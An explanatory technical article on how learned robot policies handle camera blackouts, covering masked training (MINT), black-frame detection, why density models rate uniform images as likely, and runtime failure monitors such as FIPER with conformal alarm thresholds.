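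Researchers tested a policy with masked training on Cassie, a two-legged robot walking without cameras. When a sensor in its shin failed, the ordinary policy received zeros in place of the readings, and Cassie fell. With the masked-training policy, Cassie kept walking even when all four of the tested leg sensors were missing. In that condition it covered 8 feet (2.4 metres) in 7.65 seconds, somewhat faster than the 9.7 seconds its speed command implied. The measured time is an average of only two trials, but the difference between walking and falling is clear.

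When Skand and colleagues left policies with only proprioception and a single colour or depth image in simulated manipulation tasks, the policies kept roughly 70–80% of their normal performance on average. However, at least one sensor was always available during training, and the method assumes that the remaining sensors provide enough information to choose the right action. Cassie's other joint sensors presumably reveal much of what the missing ones would have measured, but an arm's joint angles don't show where somebody has put a cup.

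Another method, DisDP, separates the information that sensors share from the information particular to each, so that a policy relies less on any single camera. According to *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026), DisDP's performance still collapses when every camera is lost.

### How MINT fills in the missing views

Jiang and colleagues extended masked training to the loss of all vision and added predicted images. They call the combined method MINT.

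Each policy first received 30,000 more training steps on robot demonstrations. In 60% of cases all the cameras were available, in 17% the wrist view was missing, in another 17% the third-person views were missing, and in 6% the policy had no images. Most of the simulated losses were permanent and started between 30% and 70% of the way through an episode. The rest were short interruptions.

The software also has to stop a missing camera from influencing the policy. The network's attention scores each piece of input, then converts the scores into weights. MINT adds log *m* to each score before that conversion. For a working camera, *m* is 1 and log *m* is 0, so the score doesn't change. For a missing one, *m* is 0 and log *m* is minus infinity, which makes the weight exactly zero. The pixels in that camera's slot then have no effect on the robot's movements, whatever they are.

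When a camera is lost during a task, MINT tries to replace the missing images. If the wrist camera or every camera is lost, it uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moved between the last two good frames, and shifts the last frame by continuing that movement. If only the third-person cameras are lost, it uses a world model, a network that predicts future images from the robot's actions. The world model also predicts the surviving wrist camera's view, which the software can compare with the real wrist image to check whether the model's predictions have gone wrong.

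With no camera left, there is no real image to compare with the predicted ones. The optical-flow method instead checks how consistent its shifted pictures are and how far the robot has moved. For a wrist view, the limit is 15 cm of movement or about 40 degrees of rotation. These checks begin only after 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds, so until then the policy acts on unchecked extrapolated pictures. Once a check fails, MINT withdraws the predicted view for the rest of the episode, and the policy continues with that camera marked as missing.

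The table gives retention after the loss of all vision, with the onsets of 30%, 45% and 60% in order.

| Policy | Tasks | Base model | With MINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | Pick-and-place | 0.000, 0.000, 0.010 | 0.053, 0.091, 0.166 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Small appliances | 0.110, 0.170, 0.226 | 0.307, 0.419, 0.528 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Fixtures and navigation | 0.029, 0.084, 0.119 | 0.076, 0.197, 0.378 |
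| π₀.₅ | Pick-and-place | 0.000, 0.014, 0.089 | 0.025, 0.090, 0.196 |
| π₀.₅ | Small appliances | 0.065, 0.095, 0.156 | 0.218, 0.337, 0.370 |
| π₀.₅ | Fixtures and navigation | 0.043, 0.129, 0.254 | 0.093, 0.128, 0.278 |

GR00T N1.5 achieved the best result on small appliances at the latest onset, where the share of successes it retained rose from 0.226 to 0.528. This is an average, and results varied widely between tasks. At that onset, GR00T N1.5 with MINT opened the head of the stand mixer in all 34 scenes it had solved with its cameras on, but set up a coffee mug in only one of 11.

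Pick-and-place tasks mostly failed. The model moved an object from the counter to the stove in none of 40 scenes, and from the sink to the counter in one of 42. It succeeded in 24 of 42 scenes when moving an object from the counter to a cabinet, which accounts for three quarters of its 32 blind pick-and-place successes at the latest onset. The arm may already have been holding the object in many of those scenes, but that could be just as true of the stove task, so it doesn't explain the difference. The average of 0.166 is therefore a poor guide to what a blind arm would do in any particular kitchen.

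### Where the improvement came from

Much of MINT's advantage over the base model can be achieved without training on missing views. Jiang and colleagues gave another copy of GR00T N1.5 the same amount of extra training with all its cameras working, then let it use the same predicted images as MINT. Across all 18 tasks, its retention under total loss at the latest onset was 0.279, compared with 0.124 for the base model and 0.369 for full MINT, so it achieved more than half of the gain. The base model also ran with a different interval between queries, which may account for some of that gain.

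Adding predicted images to missing-view training made almost no difference when every camera was lost. Retention at the three onsets was 0.151, 0.252 and 0.334 with missing-view training alone, and 0.147, 0.242 and 0.369 with predicted images as well. Retention with predicted images was slightly lower at the first two onsets and slightly higher at the third, and Jiang and colleagues describe the two sets of results as coinciding.

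Prediction helped more when the wrist camera still worked. When the third-person views were lost at 30% of the completion time, prediction raised retention from 0.405 to 0.504. The world model was still receiving wrist images, which showed the current scene. After a total blackout, it can only extrapolate from the last frames, so its images may give the policy a more familiar kind of input but can't show that the cup has since moved.

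MINT has also run on a real robot, the AgiBot G2, in four tabletop tasks. Jiang and colleagues report that it did better than the ordinary GR00T N1.5 in every condition with missing cameras, including the loss of all of them. The results are reasonable evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, but ten trials for each task and condition are too few to estimate its success rate precisely.

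### What "unrecoverable" means

A robot that has lost every camera can't work out the missing view from black frames, but it may still be able to restore its sight, finish its task blind, or reach a safe state without doing either.

MINT improves only the robot's chances of finishing. Even a policy that opens the mixer every time is still blind while it does so, and will be blind at the start of its next task. For restoring sight, the options depend on the cause:

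- **A crashed driver.** A restart restores the images, provided that the camera, the cable and the computer still work.
- **Water or dirt on the lens.** A wiper can clear it if the robot has one and its motor works. It won't help with a dead sensor.
- **The robot's own arm in front of the camera.** The robot can move the arm away, using its joint sensors to track the motion. Retracing the last few centimetres is probably the safest choice, since that path was clear a moment ago.
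- **A dark room.** A lamp on the robot may be enough, unless it was on the circuit that failed.
- **A dead camera.** The robot needs another sensor, such as a spare camera on a separate cable, a depth sensor that emits its own light, or touch sensors in the fingers.

Each of these needs a working actuator or a source of information other than the black image. They also take time, and an arm that keeps moving during a five-second restart may keep adding to its position error. Standing still avoids the error caused by the robot's own movement, although somebody could still push the cup.

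Some faults, such as a loose camera cable, need a person to fix them. *RAPID* (2026) describes a modular system for building and running robots. The system updates its list of available sensors whenever someone connects or disconnects a USB device. If a sensor is missing, the system substitutes zeros for its data and signals to the policy that it is missing. The robot can use the sensor's data again once someone plugs it back in. This works well for a loose cable, but a covered camera stays connected, so covering it doesn't trigger an update.

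A person can also supply information without touching the robot. Kaelbling et al. observe that a lost agent may do well to ask for directions, and they model asking as an action like any other. If someone who can see the counter answers "the cup has fallen over", that answer is far more likely in some states than in others, so *O* no longer cancels in the belief update as it does with black frames.

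A robot usually needs less information to reach a safe state than to finish its task, but it may still need a fair amount. An arm bolted to a counter can normally hold still using only its joint sensors. Cassie, a two-legged robot, cannot simply switch off. When Skand and colleagues cut its power in the middle of a squat, it fell over. They argue that a robot like this needs "best-effort control until repairs can be made", which for Cassie means continuing to balance with whatever sensors are left.

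Training a policy to continue blind may make safety harder to judge. GR00T N1.5 with MINT still failed in more than four fifths of its previously solved pick-and-place scenes at the latest onset. MAIL-Bench does not count what the arm dropped or struck when it failed, so we can't tell from retention scores whether the extra deliveries justified the extra motion.

### The camera that still reports itself as working

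MAIL-Bench also gives the policy immediate, error-free information about which cameras are lost, whereas a real robot would first have to detect the loss. At the moment of the loss, the benchmark's software discards the policy's planned movements and queries the policy again with the missing camera's availability flag set to 0. Skand and colleagues make a similar assumption about detection and list it as a limitation. *RAPID* notes that research on missing sensors typically takes detection for granted.

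If a cloth covered the lens, the flag would stay at 1, and MINT would neither mask the black frames nor replace them with a predicted view. Jiang and colleagues' software can simulate such blackouts and freezes, but they excluded these faults from the official score. MINT's retention figures therefore apply to a covered camera only if another part of the robot detects the black frame and changes the flag.

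## Recognising a black frame from the image itself

A few lines of code are enough to correct the flag of a camera that delivers black frames. A black picture has a low mean brightness. Its pixels also hardly differ from one another, so they have a low variance, which is the average squared distance of the pixel values from their mean. A program can compute both for every frame and raise an alarm after several bad frames in a row. Here is one version, for pixel values from 0 (black) to 255 (white), with thresholds that are only examples:

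```
bad = 0
each time a frame arrives or is overdue:
    if the frame is missing:               bad = bad + 1
    else if mean < 10 and variance < 20:   bad = bad + 1
    else:                                  bad = 0
    if bad = 5:  set the camera's flag to 0 and raise the alarm
```

The program needs to check both the mean and the variance of the pixel values. Suppose the kitchen is dark except for a small lamp that fills 1% of the picture with white. The mean is only 2.6, but the variance is about 644 because the lamp is much brighter than everything else. If the program checked only the mean, it would reject this picture even though it still shows where the lamp is. If it checked only the variance, it would raise an alarm whenever the camera faced a blank white wall.

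### What it costs to wait for five frames

If a camera goes black just after a good frame, the fifth black frame arrives five frame intervals later, which is 167 ms at 30 frames a second. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers 3.3 m in that time.

Waiting for several black frames in a row reduces false alarms. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is black by chance. At 108,000 frames an hour, reacting to a single black frame would raise 108 false alarms an hour. Requiring two in a row would reduce that to about one every nine hours, and requiring three would reduce it to about one in a year of continuous running. These figures assume that bad frames are independent of one another. In practice, a loose plug can spoil several in succession, which is a reason to require five.

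The software can withhold black frames from the policy while it counts them, starting with the first, and let the arm continue with movements that the policy computed from good images. In the runs by Suh and colleagues, π₀.₅ had at most a quarter of a second of such movements left. If they ran out before the count reached five, the arm could hold still for the remaining frames, which does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false.

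### Darkness, noise and old pictures

The brightness check gives the same result for a dark room, a covered lens and a sensor that outputs zeros. That is enough to protect the policy, which can't use any of these images, but not to identify what needs fixing.

Real cameras also rarely produce a perfectly black image. The sensor adds random noise, and in the dark a camera with automatic exposure lengthens the exposure and raises the gain (the amplification of the sensor's signal), which amplifies the noise too. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, the variance is 25, and the program above would classify a covered camera as working. Raising the threshold fixes this case, but the program then starts to reject dim pictures that still show something.

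Averaging several frames is a better way to separate noise from a dim scene. Noise changes from frame to frame and mostly cancels, so averaging 16 frames reduces its variance from 25 to about 1.6. The scene's contrast remains if the camera is still. But 16 frames take 0.53 seconds, about three times as long as the original count.

A frozen picture passes the brightness check because it is an ordinary photograph of the kitchen. Because of noise, two separate exposures almost never agree in every pixel, even when nothing in the kitchen moves, so an exact repeat is good evidence of a freeze. Video compression can weaken that evidence by smoothing the noise away. The detector that Suh and colleagues used in the simulator relies on exact zeros and exact repeats, which works there because software produces the faults. A cloth over a real lens would probably produce neither.

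### Signals from the camera itself

Much of this ambiguity disappears if the camera sends a little information along with the pixels.

| Signal | How it works | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame counter | The camera adds 1 for every exposure | A repeated number means an old frame; a gap means lost frames | A covered lens, because every black frame gets a new number |
| Timestamp | The camera records when it took the picture | A picture that is too old to act on | A covered lens, and any error in the camera's clock |
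| Checksum | The camera computes a number from the pixels and the receiver computes it again | Damage to the data on the way | A black or old picture that arrives intact |
| Exposure data | The camera reports its exposure time and gain | A camera already at its limits that still sees nothing | Whether the darkness is in the room or on the lens |

A frame counter detects only faults that occur after the frames are numbered. Ceccarelli and Secci list a stalled image processor as a cause of frozen pictures. If the driver numbers the frames after they leave that processor, it will give each repeat of the frozen picture a new number, so the number has to come from the sensor.

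None of the four signals reveals a hand over the lens, so the robot still needs the pixel check. An engineer can test all the checks by feeding them faulty images. Ceccarelli and Secci built a software library that generates such images and used it on six object detectors and a simulated self-driving car.

### Switching on a lamp

A robot can also act and check how the image changes. This test helps identify the cause of a black frame when the result is more likely under one cause than another. If black frames are equally likely in every state, seeing one gives the robot no reason to change its belief about which state it is in.

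Suppose the robot puts the probability of a dark room at 60%, a covered lens at 30% and a dead sensor at 10%, then turns on its lamp. Suppose also that the picture brightens in 95% of dark rooms, 10% of cases with a covered lens (some light leaks in at the edges) and 1% of cases with a dead sensor. If the picture brightens, the probability of a dark room rises to 95%, and the robot can see again.

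If the picture stays black, the robot can raise the gain. A live sensor should then show more noise, even if a cloth is covering the camera. This example assumes that noise increases in 90% of live sensors and 5% of dead ones. The table shows the updated probabilities after each negative result. All the starting figures are invented to illustrate the method.

| Cause | Before any test | Still black with the lamp on | No extra noise with more gain |
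|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 60% | 8% | 2% |
| Covered lens | 30% | 68% | 22% |
| Dead sensor | 10% | 25% | 76% |

If the noise had increased, the estimated probability that the lens was covered would have risen to 88% instead. The robot could then ask a person to take the cloth off the camera, which is more useful than reporting "camera error".

A blinking lamp can also reveal a frozen picture, because the brightness of a live picture should follow the lamp's on-off pattern while a frozen one stays the same. The arm doesn't have to move for this test, which is an advantage when the cameras may not be working and the arm is holding hot coffee.

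If the test lamp has failed, a dark room looks like a covered lens, so the robot should check separately that the lamp draws current. A longer exposure blurs everything that moves, and an exposure of a fifth of a second limits the camera to five frames a second. It seems sensible to stop the arm before starting an active test.

### A learned detector that ranks black frames as normal

Rejecting images to which a density model assigns a low likelihood fails badly for black frames. Researchers have proposed this method since the 1990s, and it seems more sophisticated than hand-set thresholds. A density model is a network that has learned what ordinary images look like. It gives every possible image a likelihood, a score for how probable that image is under the patterns in the training data.

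In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives their results in bits per value, roughly how many bits it would take to store each number in the image using the model. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

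| Test image | Model trained on photographs | Model trained on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the familiar kind | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from another collection | 2.389 (house numbers) | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| One uniform shade | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

A likelihood threshold would reject the random noise but accept all the other images, including the uniform ones, which have no content and get the highest likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models trained on photographs still gave house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs, as did two other kinds of density model.

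Nalisnick and colleagues report a black image only for the clothing model. Clothing pictures have a lot of black background, so a black frame is less unusual to that model than it would be to one trained on pictures of kitchens. But *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure in models trained on photographs and tested on uniform images in random colours. The paper measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Likelihood scored 0.024 with Glow and 0.006 with a model called PixelCNN++, so it almost always ranked the uniform image as more familiar than the photograph.

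### Why an empty image scores so high

A simplified model shows where the extra likelihood comes from. Let it predict each value in an image from the same colour value in the neighbouring pixel, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The log-likelihood of the image is then the sum, over all its values, of

−(value − neighbour)² / (2σ²) − log(σ√(2π))

The first term is a penalty for prediction error, and the second is the same for every image. Training sets σ² to the average squared error on natural images, so the penalty for a natural image averages σ²/(2σ²) = 0.5 nats per value (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). In a black frame every value equals its neighbour, so the penalty is zero.

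A 64 by 64 pixel image with three colour channels has 12,288 values. At 0.5 nats per value, the black frame therefore scores 0.5 × 12,288 = 6,144 nats higher than a typical natural image. The calculation does not depend on what the training pictures show, so training on more kitchens would not help.

The real gap is wider than half a nat (about 0.72 bits), since the photograph model separated mid-grey from real photographs by 2.9 bits per value. One likely reason is that a real model also narrows its predicted spread in smooth regions, which further raises the likelihood of a flat image.

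Serrà and colleagues tested whether models assign higher likelihood to simpler images. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until each picture was a single colour, and the likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. They also estimated each image's complexity from its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on photographs, file size and likelihood had a correlation below −0.9, so likelihood mostly measured how simple the image was.

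### Two repairs

Serrà and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the complexity. Their score is

*S* = −log₂ *p* − *L*

where both terms are in bits per value, *p* is the model's likelihood and *L* is the size of the compressed file. A high *S* marks an unfamiliar image. Suppose the model needs 3.5 bits per value for a kitchen photograph and a general-purpose compressor needs 5. The trained model does better because it has learned about kitchens, and *S* is −1.5. For a black frame the model might need 0.6 bits and the compressor almost none, so *S* is about 0.6. The compressor has now done better than the specialist, which suggests that the image isn't the specialist's kind of image.

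With this correction, the AUROC for uniform images rose to 1.000 with both models. For house numbers it reached 0.950 with one model and 0.929 with the other. It remained poor, at 0.736 and 0.535, for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs much like the training set.

Detecting black frames alone does not require the density model. In Serrà and colleagues' results, every uniform image compressed to a smaller file than every photograph, at least to the three decimal places reported. An alarm for unusually small files would have separated the two sets without a neural network, and many cameras already compress their pictures.

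The other remedy is to raise an alarm when the likelihood is too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, found that the clothing model gave the all-black image the highest density of any image they tried, yet they never saw it generate one. The most probable image can still be very rare, because vastly more images have ordinary amounts of error. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but the chance of getting it is about 1 in 38,000.

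Their test computes the average of −log *p* over the training images, then measures how far a new image's value is from that average in either direction. The image counts as unfamiliar if the distance exceeds a limit, which they set by resampling familiar images kept out of training.

In the simplified neighbour model, the total penalty for a natural image would average 6,144 nats, with a standard deviation of about 78. A black frame has no penalty, so it would lie 78 standard deviations below the average. Penalties for real photographs vary far more than this, because some show a bare wall and others a full dish rack. Serrà and colleagues tried a simple two-sided test and got AUROCs of 0.963 and 0.987 for uniform images, but only 0.458 and 0.414 for celebrity faces, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from chance.

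The two-sided test can miss a black frame that contains noise. If each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ/√2, the difference between two neighbours has a standard deviation of σ, as in a natural image. The penalty is then 0.5 nats per value again, so the noisy black frame looks typical. If σ is 10 grey levels, the noise needs a standard deviation of only about 7 grey levels, which a camera at high gain in a dark room could plausibly produce. A brightness check with a suitable threshold would still detect the black frame.

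Diffusion models, a newer type that generates images by removing noise step by step, have the same problem. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects their likelihoods, and proposed a complexity correction for them too. Detectors built around image classifiers can also miss simple images. *In or Out?* (2023) assembled 17 tests, each with 400 simple synthetic images, and suggested counting a test as failed if the detector's false-positive rate exceeded 10%. Some detectors mostly passed the test with single-colour images but failed completely on black ones. A good average score on unfamiliar photographs therefore doesn't show that a detector will notice a dead camera.

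### When unfamiliar input pushes the output towards a constant

A robot would need less detection if its network became cautious by itself when the images made no sense. There is some evidence for a tendency that designers could use in this way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar input. The outputs tended to drift towards one fixed value, close to what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the single answer that gives the lowest average training loss if the network has to ignore its input:

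*f*\* = the constant *f* that minimises the average of loss(*f*, *y*) over the training answers *y*

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers of the network. Unfamiliar images produced weaker signals there, so the output depended more on the biases, which are constants the network adds at each layer whatever the input.

Whether the constant output is cautious depends on what the network was trained to predict. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for choosing each of ten classes or abstaining. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. If the network ignores the image, any class it picks is right a tenth of the time, so the average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, which is worse than abstaining. The network did abstain more often as the images became stranger. An ordinary classifier, trained on data in which abstaining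 was never the correct answer, almost never abstained.

The same method could fail on a robot. Suppose the options are "continue" and "stop", with the same rewards, and the robot succeeded in 90% of its training attempts. The average reward for continuing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so the constant favours continuing. It would favour stopping only if fewer than 80% of the training attempts succeeded. Robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations, so an engineer would have to add failures or increase the penalty for failure.

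Kang and colleagues do not answer the question for a policy that copies demonstrations. If the policy minimises squared error, the best constant output is the average demonstrated action. When actions are small relative movements in all directions, their average may be close to no movement. When actions are target positions, the average is somewhere in the middle of the workspace, and the arm would carry the coffee there. In either case, the average gripper command could be half open, which would put the cup at risk. Without any input, the best output of a flow-matching policy such as π₀ would be a random choice from all the demonstrated actions rather than a single constant.

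Suh and colleagues' finding that blackouts suppress movement looks a little like this drift, but the dropped objects show that less movement isn't always safer. The drift also has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces, an age-estimation network's predictions moved further from its constant, towards older ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. A dark frame full of sensor noise could cause a similar error.

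### Asking whether the strange part matters

A robot that raised an alarm at every unfamiliar image would stop for harmless changes, such as a repainted ceiling. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) tried to make a small robot car call for help only when the unfamiliar part of the image affected the car's risk of crashing.

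Their method first compresses the camera image into 32 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode images and rebuild them. Because the encoding is uncertain, the software draws several versions of those numbers and decodes each into an image like the ones from training. A second network then predicts from each image how soon the car will crash if it carries out its planned steering. If all the decoded images lead to the same prediction, the strangeness probably doesn't matter. If the predictions disagree, it might. The car asks for a person when

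μ − β × σ < 2 seconds

where μ is the average predicted time to a crash, σ is the standard deviation of the predictions and β sets how careful the car should be.

McAllister and colleagues trained the system on images from one building and tested it on recordings from another. They assumed that a person who was called would always prevent the crash. The table shows the share of crashes averted when the car drove itself 50% or 90% of the time. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, and the disagreement between them measures uncertainty.

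| Method | 50% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Image likelihood alone | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| Single crash predictor | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| Ensemble of crash predictors | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble with decoded images | 91.4% | 64.0% |

Decoding the images helped a little when the car could call a person often, but not at 90% autonomy. Most of the benefit came from predicting crashes. Likelihood alone did worse than calling a person at random half the time, which would avert roughly half the crashes. Just before a crash, a plain wall may fill the picture, and density models give such simple images a high likelihood.

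McAllister and colleagues did not test a black frame, and it isn't clear how their car would respond to one. If the encoder were very uncertain, the decoded images would differ, the crash predictions would disagree and the car would call for help. But the encoder was not trained on black frames, and they acknowledge that this is a weakness for unfamiliar images in general. They also found that the encoder rarely gave unfamiliar images encodings unlike those of training images. The decoder might therefore turn a black frame into a clear picture of an empty corridor, and the car would drive on. Monitors that use a policy's internal features or proposed actions have the same problem, but a brightness check placed before the encoder would avoid it by catching the black frame first.

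## Monitoring a learned policy for unfamiliar input

A brightness check catches a black frame but misses a lens half covered with flour, or a cup whose shape the policy never learned to grasp. Engineers can't write a rule for every such problem, so many runtime monitors measure how unfamiliar the policy's input is, how much its proposed actions vary, or both.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which combines the two. FIPER is meant to predict that an attempt will fail while there is still time to intervene. It needs only successful runs for training, which is practical because making a real robot fail on purpose can damage it, and nobody could list every way it might fail.

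### Unfamiliar images

FIPER measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation, a method that uses two neural networks. The target network *g* has random weights that never change, so its output is an arbitrary but fixed function of its input. The predictor network *f* learns to reproduce that output on observations *O* from successful runs. The score is the squared distance between the two outputs:

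*s*(*O*) = ‖*f*(*O*) − *g*(*O*)‖²

Suppose each network outputs two numbers. For a familiar view of the counter, the target gives (0.20, −0.70) and the predictor gives (0.25, −0.68), so the score is about 0.003. For a strange view, the target gives (0.20, −0.70) again, but the predictor, which was not trained on such views, gives (0.90, 0.10), so the score is 1.13. Because the target is random, its output follows no general principle that the predictor could learn, and the predictor tends to match it only near the training data.

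In FIPER, both networks receive embeddings from the policy's own image encoder rather than raw pixels. Römer and colleagues argue that unusual embeddings are better signs of failure than unusual images. Reusing the encoder also lets the predictor learn from as few as 10 runs, but it makes the monitor depend on that encoder. If the encoder gave a black frame an embedding close to that of a dim kitchen, the score would stay low.

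### Undecided actions

The policies that FIPER monitors generate actions partly at random, so the software can sample a batch of action chunks for the same observation and compare them. Variance is a poor measure of their disagreement. If eight of 16 samples pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and eight pass 10 cm to the right, their standard deviation is 10 cm, although both routes may be good. If the 16 samples are spread evenly across the same range, with some going through the obstacle, the standard deviation is only about 6 cm.

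FIPER uses entropy instead. The software divides the space of gripper positions into cells of a fixed size and finds the share *p* of the samples that falls in each cell. For each future step in the chunk it computes

−Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

and then adds the results over all the steps. The two tidy routes give 1 bit per step. Sixteen samples in 16 different cells give 4 bits, and 16 samples in one cell give 0.

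Both scores can jump briefly in a run that goes on to succeed, so FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent queries and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. Römer and colleagues found that judging each query separately flagged most successful runs. Adding up the scores from the start of the run made alarms late, and it detected failures largely because failed runs last longer.

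Requiring both sums to be high avoids a false alarm when a wall has been repainted, because the images look unfamiliar but the policy's actions stay consistent. The same rule can miss a blackout. If a policy outputs the same action every time it receives black frames, the entropy is 0 and FIPER raises no alarm, however high the image score is.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A score needs a threshold, and conformal calibration provides one with a known bound on false alarms. In its simplest form, the engineer collects *M* normal runs and records the highest score in each. For a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest of these *M* values, where

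*k* = (*M* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 50 normal runs and a target of 5%, this is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest value.

The formula comes from ranking runs by their highest scores. If a new normal run is independent of the 50 calibration runs and happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. It exceeds the 49th smallest calibration value only if it comes 50th or 51st, so the probability is 2/51, or 3.9%. With the 48th smallest value as the threshold, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the target.

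Fifty runs are too few for a 1% target. The formula gives 51 × 0.99 = 50.49, which rounds up to 51, and there is no 51st value. A 1% target needs at least 99 runs, and with 99 the threshold is the highest value. Römer and colleagues had only 10 calibration runs for each of their two real robots, which is too few for any target below 1/11, or 9.1%. They averaged their results over targets from 1% to 10%.

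The bound applies to whole runs, so an arm that makes 200 deliveries a day could raise 10 false alarms a day and still meet a 5% target. The bound is also an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the engineer might have collected. For a particular set, there is about a 28% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%. If the kitchen changes, the bound no longer holds, because the new runs come from different conditions.

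More importantly for a blackout, the bound does not limit how many faults the monitor misses, because it is calculated only from fault-free runs. A monitor that gave every run a random score would meet the same 5% target but catch only about 4% of blackouts.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds. This can't happen more often than the image score alone exceeds its threshold, so the bound on false alarms still holds. If either score could raise the alarm, a 5% target for each would guarantee only a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

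### How well FIPER predicts failures

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. In simulation, a robot arm pushed blocks into boxes of matching colours, another stacked blocks, and a simple agent pushed a T-shaped object into place. In the real tasks, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. To provoke failures, they changed the blocks' sizes, the target positions, the shape of the T, and the starting positions of the rope and the chair. They also twisted the rope about its own axis. The twist does not show in the first image, but it makes the rope spring back after the robot lays it down.

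They compared three kinds of threshold. The constant threshold is the one derived above. The conformal band varies over the run. Some calibration runs set the average score at each moment, and the others set how far above that average a normal run may go. The pointwise threshold also varies over the run, but it treats each moment separately, and the false-alarm bound does not cover it.

| Threshold | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs not flagged | Average time of alarm |
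|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% of maximum run length |
| Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Pointwise | 92% | 65% | 30% |

FIPER's main results use the pointwise threshold, which doesn't guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate. With this threshold, FIPER caught 92% of failures. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failed and successful runs that it classified correctly, was 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5. It therefore also raised an alarm in about a third of the successful runs.

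Even with the two thresholds that have the guarantee, FIPER flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs, more than any of the target rates used. This is probably because most test runs included unfamiliar objects or positions, and the guarantee applies only to runs like the calibration runs. A household robot would have the same problem whenever somebody bought new cups.

Accuracy ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for the chair, although each real task had only 20 test runs. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on the same five tasks, which probably inflated all the methods' scores somewhat.

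The alarm times count from the start of the run, not from the moment something goes wrong, so they don't show how fast FIPER would react to a camera fault. An alarm 30% of the way through a 15-second run comes at 4.5 seconds. In the tests by Suh and colleagues, GR00T without proprioception was dropping objects within 2.5 seconds of a wrist-camera blackout.

### Learning from success alone

FIPER builds on FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*. Like FIPER, FAIL-Detect learns only from successful runs. It turns the policy's observations, actions or both into a single score and uses a conformal band to set the threshold. Xu and colleagues compared several scores, including random network distillation and a measure of how jerky the planned motion is. They preferred logpZO, which uses a network trained to transform familiar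 observations into random noise centred on zero. Unfamiliar observations should end up far from zero, so the score is the squared distance from zero. LogpZO is quick to compute because it doesn't require a batch of sampled actions.

The tests on real robots included folding a towel while a person pulled at it, and starting with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it. These are good tests of unfamiliar scenes, but the cameras worked throughout.

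In principle, logpZO could miss a black frame if the frame's embedding landed unusually close to the centre, much as a one-sided likelihood test misses uniform images. Nobody seems to have checked where the embedding lands.

### Comparing successive plans

Sentinel, an earlier monitor from 2024 included in Agia's dissertation, uses the policy's actions. A policy might plan 16 steps, carry out eight and then plan 16 more. The last eight steps of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same period. Sentinel's consistency check, called STAC, samples many plans at each query and measures how much the old and new distributions of actions differ over those eight steps. Large differences suggest that the policy's plans are inconsistent from one query to the next. Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to assess task progress from images, in order to detect failures in which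 the robot moves steadily but gets nowhere.

A blind policy can pass the consistency check. If black frames make the policy output "move 2 mm to the left" at every step, the old and new plans agree exactly where they overlap, so their difference is zero while the arm drifts off the counter. The check can also miss a blind policy that acts at random. If the policy draws each action from the same broad mixture of demonstrated movements at every query, individual samples differ widely but the two distributions match. FIPER's entropy score would detect the random policy but not the constant one.

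It is unclear whether real policies behave in either way under a full blackout. Suh and colleagues found that black frames tended to make policies move less, which is weak evidence for the constant case. But the policies also switched between opening and closing the gripper more often, and STAC might detect that.

The vision-language model could detect that the arm isn't making progress if it has a working camera. If it receives the robot's own black images, it can at best report that there is nothing to judge. Römer and colleagues also object that such models are slow and tend to raise the alarm only after an error is visible.

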